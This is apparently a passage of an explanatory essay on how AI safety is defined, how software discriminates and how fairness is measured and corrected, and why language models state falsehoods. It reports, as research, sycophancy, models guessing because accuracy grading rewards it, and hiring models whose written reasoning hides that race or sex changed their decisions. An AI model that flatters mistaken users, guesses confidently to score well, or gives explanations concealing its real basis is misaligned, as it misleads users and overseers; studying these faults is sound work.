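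He even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because a general-purpose model has no single setting in which to assess it. That seems too strong as advice to a buyer. The medical software firm still has to choose a model, and one that produces half as many false warnings will make the hospital safer, all else being equal. Measurements of the model are useful evidence, but they can't settle the question alone.

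Dobbe is less clear about whether discrimination is a safety harm. He describes the persecution of a group through facial recognition as a grave safety concern, but elsewhere he lists fairness and justice among the "other public values" that safety methods have helped to promote. The second passage suggests that engineers could apply these methods to discrimination without first agreeing on whether it is a safety harm.

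Khlaaf mainly objects to confusing safety with value alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She regards value alignment as a kind of system requirement, which states what the system should do, whereas safety concerns the harm that can follow even when the system meets that requirement. In her example, a self-driving car must move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

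The same distinction applies to bias. Even if a company trains its language model to avoid stereotypes and succeeds by its own measure, the model may still harm some groups of patients when a hospital uses it, so the hospital needs to assess the risks of its own use.

Khlaaf counts discrimination as a safety concern. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* rates the severity of biased output as "critical" in its example because the resulting discrimination may physically or mentally injure several people. She also proposes that every risk assessment consider characteristics such as age, disability, language and race. However, she admits that nobody can yet quantify the "ethical failures" of AI as engineers quantify the failures of industrial control systems. This makes it difficult to say how much of this risk would be tolerable.

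### A word that has spread

Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the wider meaning of safety is an improvement. They call this widening "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. One of Haslam's examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word later spread "vertically" to milder behaviour, such as single or unintended acts, and "horizontally" to new settings, such as offices and the internet.

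According to Fearnley and Habli, safety has expanded horizontally to include algorithmic bias, false news and human extinction, and vertically to include everyday emotional wellbeing. One of their examples is a 2023 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, that classed both discriminatory hiring software and self-driving car crashes as accidental harms.

Part of this expansion may result from how the comparison was made. Fearnley and Habli compare safety engineers' definitions with statements from governments, AI researchers and campaigners, who may never have used the narrow definition. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are also tracking a shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. The two meanings do differ, but it is less certain that a single concept has changed over time.

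They see two benefits in the wider meaning. Analysts who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how risks combine, as false warnings and unread notes do in the hospital. Developers also have to say which harms they mean when they write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

Defining safety broadly causes disputes within the field and makes the term less meaningful. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration from the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli add that a vague definition helps companies present general model improvements as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

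Another critic, the journalist Reed Albergotti, compared the broad view of AI safety to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for preventing discrimination. His comparison is a good argument for dividing the work, but the United States has a separate agency for employment discrimination. A narrow definition of safety does little damage if another body deals with the harms it leaves out, but otherwise those harms may go unexamined.

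### What official definitions include

UL 3115, published in October 2025, sets broad certification requirements for the safety of AI-based products. *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, from the US testing and certification company UL Solutions, describes the requirements as covering technical, ethical and governance matters. UL Solutions lists fairness and freedom from bias among the subjects of its assessments, alongside reliability, privacy and safety itself. The list doesn't name false information or over-reliance, although the requirements on human control and oversight are relevant to over-reliance.

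A certificate is weaker evidence of fairness than this list suggests. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), chief scientist Robert Slone says the company currently works only from documents that customers submit and does no physical testing. A certificate covers one version of a product for one use, and Slone says it doesn't mean the product is free of risk. UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March, for an energy management system and a smart-building platform. Neither shows much about how the assessors would judge hiring software.

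UL 3115 is not yet a full UL standard, which makes it quicker to revise. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *UL 3115* (2026), commission staff planned to attend an online meeting of the UL 3115 technical committee in June 2026.

Fearnley and Habli note that the UK's AI Safety Institute originally counted "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination" as relevant to safety. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

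In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. The framework treats "safe" and "fair" as separate qualities of trustworthy AI, and it defines "safe" in terms of human life, health, property and the environment. The proposed deletions would therefore narrow the guide without changing its definition of safety.

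The British and American decisions changed what officials would work on. Neither government based its decision on new evidence that biased or false output had become less harmful, so the decisions add little to the argument over definitions.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four "systemic risks" that providers of the most advanced models must always assess if they sign its safety chapter. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. "Systemic" here refers to the large-scale effects of powerful models, whereas Fearnley and colleagues have social injustice in mind. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination, but the final list omits it. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a provider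 could still have to assess discrimination if it judged the risk serious enough.

The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, has also changed its coverage, giving more prominence to over-reliance and less to discrimination. According to Dobbe, the 2025 edition defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and listed bias, poor reliability and loss of control as malfunctions. The 2026 edition kept a section on reliability, which covers false statements, but dropped the separate section on bias. It added a section on risks to human autonomy, which discusses automation bias and the effects of AI use on critical thinking.

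Liability law has to be more exact, because a court must decide whether a particular person can claim compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. According to its introductory text, discrimination, privacy breaches and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability under the directive, though other laws may still provide compensation.

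If the hospital's software were defective, a patient who relapsed after a false drug warning could therefore claim for the illness. A patient who developed complications because of an unfairly low score could also claim, but only for the complications, not for the unfairness. An applicant rejected by biased hiring software would have to rely on discrimination law.

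## How software discriminates, and how that is measured and corrected

An applicant who sues for discrimination has to show that the software put people like her at a disadvantage. To fix the software, an engineer has to find the cause of that disadvantage, which may be the training data, the outcome the developers chose to predict, the information the model receives about each person, or the cutoff that turns a score into a decision.

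### Missing people and unfair records

A model learns little about people who rarely appear in its training data. Suppose a model is trained and tested on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 speak a minority language. It is wrong about 5% of the majority and 30% of the minority. That makes 475 errors in the first group and 150 in the second, so the overall error rate is 6.25%. A developer who looks only at the overall rate may be satisfied with the model. More data would probably help if it covered minority-language speakers as fully as the other patients.

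More data does not help when the records are unfair. A model learns to reproduce recorded answers, called labels. In hiring, the label might be whether a manager hired each past applicant. If managers turned down qualified women, the records mark those women as unsuitable, and a model that predicts the labels perfectly will turn down similar women in future. An accuracy test that uses the same records will count these rejections as correct. Criminal records have a similar weakness because they usually show whom the police arrested again rather than who committed another crime.

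### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Labels can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A patient's record contains no single number for medical need, so developers often predict a measurable proxy instead. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this "label bias" when the proxy is biased, and tells developers to check whether their target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs.

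The best-known case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) described it as typical of an industry whose products affected millions of people. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. According to *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), lecture slides that reprint part of the study, the health system automatically qualified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the extra help. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

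The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker, with more chronic conditions, higher blood pressure, and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference was $1,801 a year. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, it was still $1,144. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can make it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to lower trust in the health system and to evidence that some doctors perceive Black patients differently. Patients who receive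 less care cost less, so an accurate forecast of their costs underestimates their need.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A rebuilt model might select a different share, because the simulation measured health by counting chronic conditions, and one severe illness can require more care than three mild ones. However, the blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the counting method is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

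### Clues to group membership and shared cutoffs

The cost model's developers had left race out of its inputs, a common way to try to prevent discrimination. This rarely works if other information reveals a person's group. A postcode, first name or college can each suggest someone's race, and a model can combine several weak clues into a fairly reliable estimate without any programmer intending it.

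Other features reflect how people use a service. The bias checklist describes a model for predicting strokes in which accidental injury, sinusitis and colon cancer screening were significant predictors. These identify patients who see doctors often, though they aren't relevant to strokes. The model may therefore perform differently for patients who seldom seek care, and if some groups have worse access to doctors, those groups will bear more of the errors.

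Discrimination can also enter at the last step, when someone sets a cutoff. In a paper included in a Data Responsibly course reader (2025), Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich imagine a college that admits students on a single test score. One group scores lower because of its members' circumstances, not their talent. The college sets one cutoff without considering groups, and this excludes nearly everyone in the disadvantaged group.

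A shared cutoff is also unfair when the same score corresponds to different levels of need in different groups. Suppose a score of 60 from the hospital's model corresponds to a 30% chance of needing a clinic visit for most patients, but a 50% chance for patients with thin records. If the program recommends a visit only for scores above 70, it won't recommend one for anyone who scores 60, although the patients with thin records are much more likely to need it.

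### Three measures of fairness

To check for discrimination, an analyst compares the software's predictions for each group with what happened. In the simplest case, the software either flags a person or does not. A flag might mean "needs a clinic visit" or "likely to reoffend". The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the software flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it does not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct.

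Three common definitions of fairness use these quantities:

- **Demographic parity** means that the software flags the same share of each group.
- **Equalised odds** means that the groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.
- **Equal predictive value** means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group.

For the hospital, demographic parity would require the program to recommend visits to equal shares of both language groups, even if one group were older and sicker. Under equalised odds, patients who need a visit would not be missed more often in one language group than in the other. Equal predictive value would mean that a doctor could rely equally on recommendations for patients in either group.

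All three sound reasonable, but they can conflict, as a dispute over a program called COMPAS showed. US courts used COMPAS to assess how likely defendants were to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to receive a high-risk rating. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both could be right, because a rating that is equally reliable for two groups with different recorded rates of reoffending will produce the kind of disparity ProPublica found.

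### Why the measures conflict

Her proof rests on an equation that holds within any group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that has the outcome:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting correct and false flags. In a group of N people, pN have the outcome, and the software correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so the number of false flags is the product of these two expressions. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

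Now suppose that two groups differ only in their base rates. In each group, a flag is 80% reliable and the software misses 20% of the people with the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
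| Share of the group flagged | 50% | 20% |

The software has equal predictive value for both groups, but among people who do not have the outcome, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to be falsely flagged. The software also fails demographic parity.

Equalizing one measure across the groups makes another worse. If the developers flag more people in group B until its false positive rate is also 0.20, while keeping the share of missed cases the same, the group will have 160 false flags and 160 correct ones, so only half of its flags will be correct. They could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping its flags 80% reliable, but the software would then miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome. Demographic parity is also hard to combine with equal reliability. If the software flags 350 people in each group, at most 200 of the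 flags in group B can be correct, or 57%.

Software that gets some flags right can satisfy both equalised odds and equal predictive value only if the groups' base rates are equal or there are no false positives. Greater accuracy reduces the conflict. If 95% of flags were correct and the software missed 5% of cases, the two groups' false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, narrowing the gap from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

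The COMPAS data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were recorded as reoffending. With those base rates, equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual gap was larger, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of White reoffenders. Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at the higher cutoff preferred by ProPublica's critics, who had argued that ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low.

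The measure to prioritize depends on what a flag leads to. If a court gives longer sentences to people rated high-risk, the harm falls on those who are falsely flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy in which high-risk defendants receive the maximum sentence and everyone else receives the minimum. If the two sentences differ by 12 months and the groups have the false positive rates in the table, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in group B (12 × 0.15). In the hospital, a flag brings extra care, so misses matter most and developers should start by comparing false negative rates.

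Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich see the conflict as a sign of a deeper problem. They argue that when people have had unequal chances in life, no selection procedure can both reward existing qualifications and treat people with similar future prospects alike. This interpretation fits hiring and education well, but it fits medicine less well, since one group may have a higher rate of an illness merely because its members are older.

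Equalised odds and equal predictive value also depend on the label. The health program would have looked fair to anyone who checked its predictions against costs, because it predicted costs accurately for both groups. The researchers found the problem only when they compared its scores with a separate measure of health. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to trust the recorded outcome before choosing a measure of fairness.

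### Correcting the software

Developers can intervene before training by changing the data. The most direct correction for the health program is to predict illness rather than cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a method for choosing among possible labels. The researchers took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and compared total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions as labels. They concluded that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased label. Developers would need to know the race of the patients in the sample, but not of every patient the program later scored.

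If no better label exists, developers can give some records more weight than others. Suppose a company's records contain 100 men, of whom managers hired 60, and 100 women, of whom they hired 20. The overall hiring rate is 40%, so with equal treatment managers would have hired 40 women. Each hired woman's record therefore gets a weight of 2 in training (40 / 20), and each rejected woman's gets 0.75 (60 / 80). The same calculation gives hired men less weight and rejected men more. This method takes very little computing, but developers must know the sex of everyone in the training data. It also assumes that the whole difference in hiring was unfair, and if that is wrong, the model learns a false pattern from the new weights.

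Correction during training changes what counts as a good model. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its errors. Developers can add a penalty for a gap between groups:

total = error rate + λ × gap

The number λ sets how much the gap matters. One model might have an error rate of 10% and a gap of 12 percentage points, and another an error rate of 12% and a gap of 2 points. With λ at 0.1, the first scores 11.2 and the second 12.2, so training favours the first because its score is lower. With λ at 0.5, the scores are 16 and 13, so training favours the second. The mathematics doesn't determine the right value of λ, so someone has to decide how many extra errors to accept for a smaller gap.

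Developers can also include group membership in the training data. A model trained without race may use postcodes as a substitute for it, and including race lets the model separate the two effects. When the software is in use, developers enter the same value for everyone's race, so that race no longer affects the score. They therefore need people's actual race only for training. The effects are easiest to separate in simple models that add up the effect of each feature, because a complex model may combine race with other features in ways that are hard to undo.

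Both methods require access to the training process. A company that has bought a finished model can usually adjust only its outputs, most simply by setting a different score cutoff for each group. This needs no retraining, but it requires data on the group of every person scored, and two people with the same score may receive different decisions.

Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich offer two justifications for separate cutoffs in their college example. The first is that the test underestimates the abilities of the disadvantaged group. A college could check this by seeing whether students it admits with lower scores do as well as the others. The second is a moral claim that no test of the software could confirm: applicants who rank equally high within their own groups have made the same effort and deserve the same chance. The researchers also discuss a view based on the philosopher John Rawls,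 which would add tutoring or scholarships because students from the disadvantaged group still face greater obstacles after admission.

Separate cutoffs may also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can therefore face legal trouble for using a test that disadvantages one group, and also for using separate cutoffs, the simplest way to correct it. Changing the label or improving the data avoids this problem but takes more work.

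### Hiring audits of language models

Language models make some of these corrections harder, because a company that licenses a model usually can't change its training data or see its scores. The company can still instruct the model not to discriminate, which is the easiest correction to make.

Researchers test such instructions with a method from field experiments on employers, in which they send out résumés that are identical except for the names. The two sets of applicants are therefore equally qualified, so the fairness measures no longer conflict, and any consistent gap in interview rates must come from the names. The method would not have detected the problem with the health program, however, because that program never received the patients' race.

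In early audits of language models, adding a sentence or two against bias removed nearly all of the gap between demographic groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held under more realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, with names that signalled a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked whether to offer an interview. They averaged the results across four anti-bias instructions.

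With only the résumé and the anti-bias instructions, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then left the instructions unchanged and added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. The gap for Mistral Small, a model whose weights anyone can download, rose from 2 to 11 points.

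The gaps were also hard to predict. The racial gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For some combinations of model, company and instruction, the difference reached 15 points. An employer that tested its instructions and then changed a sentence could not rely on the earlier result.

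Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of its culture caused the gaps, but the gaps remained about as large after they removed it, and the cause is still unclear.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A recruiter who checked such explanations for discrimination would find only plausible comments about skills and experience.

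Removing names was not enough either. In another test, the researchers replaced the names on the résumés with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, indicated Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. The models favoured applicants linked to the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and region, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race. The correction the researchers tried next provided stronger evidence, because it targeted race specifically and greatly reduced the gap.

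That correction changes a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. The researchers used invented examples that differed in race or sex and compared the average activations for the two groups. The difference between the averages gives a direction, u, along which the model distinguishes them. They then found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions on that direction. Whenever the model processes an application, the method replaces each activation v with:

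v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u is the activation's position along the direction. If the average positions are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves every activation to position 2 and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers made this edit in every layer, for both race and sex.

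In the four downloadable models that were edited, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edits also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the larger and smaller versions of Gemma-3. The method needs group labels for its invented examples but not for real applicants, which avoids the main drawback of separate cutoffs. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a customer who can only send text to a commercial model can't use it.

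Other audits have found that models favour different groups. A larger study by An, Huang and colleagues (2025) used prompts that included job descriptions and locations, and found differences of only a percentage point or two. The models favoured women but gave lower scores to Black men. JobFair, a 2024 set of tests, also found a bias against male candidates, and a 2025 study by Kamruzzaman and Kim found a bias against applicants with disabilities. The results agree better on sex than on race. Differences in models and prompts probably explain some of the disagreement, since Karvonen and Marks showed how much a few added sentences can change the results. It would be unsafe to assume that a hiring model favours or disfavours a particular group without testing it in the form the employer will use.

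The tests by Karvonen and Marks still simplified real hiring. They generally omitted detailed job descriptions, compared only Black with White and male with female applicants, and did not examine age or disability. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones they used, so the exact gaps may no longer apply. All these audits tested models alone, and a recruiter who sees a biased recommendation may or may not follow it.

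### Mobley v. Workday

The main US court case about hiring software concerns age and disability as well as race. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs also argue that the mention of Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race.

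The audit by Karvonen and Marks gives that argument some support, because the models it tested did respond to Morehouse. However, they favoured applicants linked to Morehouse, and none of the models was Workday's product. The audit shows that software can pick up such a clue, but not that Workday's tools did so or that the clue counted against Mobley.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past bias, a problem similar to that of unfair labels. Workday disputes this and says its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the case continue under the theory of "disparate impact", which holds that an apparently neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the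 harm.

Workday also argues that it is the wrong defendant because employers control how they sort and reject applicants. In July 2024 the judge let the plaintiffs pursue the company as an agent of those employers. The ruling matters for other vendors too, because a vendor that escaped liability could sell the same biased tool to thousands of employers and leave each to discover the problem separately.

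In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim against Workday. The company had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge found a common injury, the loss of a chance to compete on equal terms. HR Dive reports that Workday wanted that summer to exclude people screened by HiredScore, a product with its own AI features, but the judge ordered it to list customers that had used those features.

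Federal support for this kind of claim has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, backed Mobley when Workday first tried to have the case dismissed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to stop using disparate impact in its enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. The order didn't change the statutes that private plaintiffs rely on, so Mobley's case continued.

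*Workday AI bias case moves forward* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the judge again refused to dismiss the claims in June 2026. The law firm Duane Morris describes a ruling on the plaintiffs' third amended complaint as mostly procedural and says the court rejected most of Workday's objections. On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability.

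Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. In one, Workday opposes the nationwide classes, which it says would include millions of people. In the other, it asks the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the great majority of them. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not.

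The comparison between employers is weaker than it seems, because most applicants would report rejection or silence whether or not AI had screened them. Employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. It would be more useful to compare how often each age group advanced at the two kinds of employer.

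Nobody appears to have made that comparison. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The lack of age data makes unfairness hard to prove, since all three fairness measures require an analyst to know who belongs to which group, but it doesn't show that the tools were fair. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Judge Lin will hear arguments on both filings on 9 March 2027.

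## How software produces false information, and how that is measured and reduced

A single false statement is easier to find than discrimination if the person checking it has a reliable source. A pharmacist could check the hospital's drug warning against a reference work and quickly see that the two medicines are safe together. Explaining why the language model wrote the warning is harder.

### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

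A language model writes by picking a likely continuation of a text, adding it and predicting again. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the words that come next in a huge collection of text. Neither process checks whether a statement is true. For example, "Do not take with" is a common phrase in medical writing and a drug name is likely to follow it, so the model can produce a fluent warning about a harmless combination of drugs.

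For well-known facts, the likely continuation is usually the true one. Country capitals appear so often in training text that models rarely get them wrong. A private person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never, but the model has still learned what birthdays look like and can produce a plausible date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

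Other errors come from how a model represents text. Language models process chunks of letters called tokens, and a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

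The training text can also be wrong or out of date. If regulators withdraw a drug warning after a model's training ends, the model may keep repeating it. Many products therefore search for current documents and pass them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval. But the search may find an old page or nothing useful, and the model may then give whatever answer its training makes likely.

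Later training can add a further problem. After pretraining, companies usually train a model on people's judgements of its answers. If those people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement even when the user is mistaken, a fault known as sycophancy. A doctor who asks "These two drugs are dangerous together, aren't they?" may then get a yes, where a neutral question would have got a no. A BBC/EBU toolkit on AI and news lists sycophancy as one form of excessive sensitivity to the wording of a question. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.)

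### Why clean training text is not enough

Kalai and colleagues proved that a pretrained model would still make errors even if a company removed every falsehood from its training text. They published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Their proof links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are false, drawn evenly from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement "valid" if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

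share of errors in writing ≥ 2 × share of errors in the test − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

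A birthday that never appears in the training text shows how the formula works. One date is true and 364 are false, and a model with no information gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so its test error is 0.5. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is consistent with the error rate of a model that picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

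The factor of 2 arises because a false statement above the cutoff has a probability of more than 1/E when the model writes, but only half of 1/E in the test. It therefore counts at least twice as much in writing. For true statements below the cutoff, the reasoning depends on calibration. A calibrated model must give statements below the cutoff about as much total probability as they have in real text. The few true ones can account for only a little of that probability, so the rest goes to false ones.

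From this, Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher sees 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many facts the text left out.

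The full formula subtracts two corrections, 2/E and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, each correction is about half a percentage point, so the minimum error for a calibrated model falls from 20% to 18.9%. With 10,000 examples, the second correction alone is 90 percentage points, so the formula no longer gives a minimum error above zero.

The theory doesn't explain every falsehood. Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though authors and publishers mention most books and articles many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. *Innovation* (2026) points out another limitation, in the 2024 framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala that the theory extends. That framework treats anything in the source text as a "fact", whether or not it is true. A model trained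 on Wikipedia would therefore count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes.

The proof also does not mean that hallucination is inevitable in a finished product. A program with a fixed table of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. Such a program would imitate ordinary text poorly, and pretraining aims for good imitation, but later training can move a model toward admitting what it doesn't know.

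### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do so because of how developers test models. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns more on average (0.1 points) than abstaining (zero). Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave only partial credit.

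Choosing a model by accuracy alone can favor the less trustworthy one. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

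p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only if p is greater than t. The table shows what a model with 60% confidence should do.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% sure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
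| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper misprints the cost at 0.75 as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it to 3.)

Abstaining can cause harm, which the rule doesn't account for. If the hospital's model calculates a 60% chance that two drugs are dangerous together and gives no answer, a patient may go home on a dangerous combination. Abstaining is safe in that case only if the program then sends the question to a pharmacist.

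In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores discourage a known remedy. They had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and then compare its two answers. The software gave the first answer only if the two agreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Correct, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Correct, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
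|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy. A company competing on an accuracy leaderboard would have a reason not to use it. When the questions stated how errors would count, the check improved every model's score.

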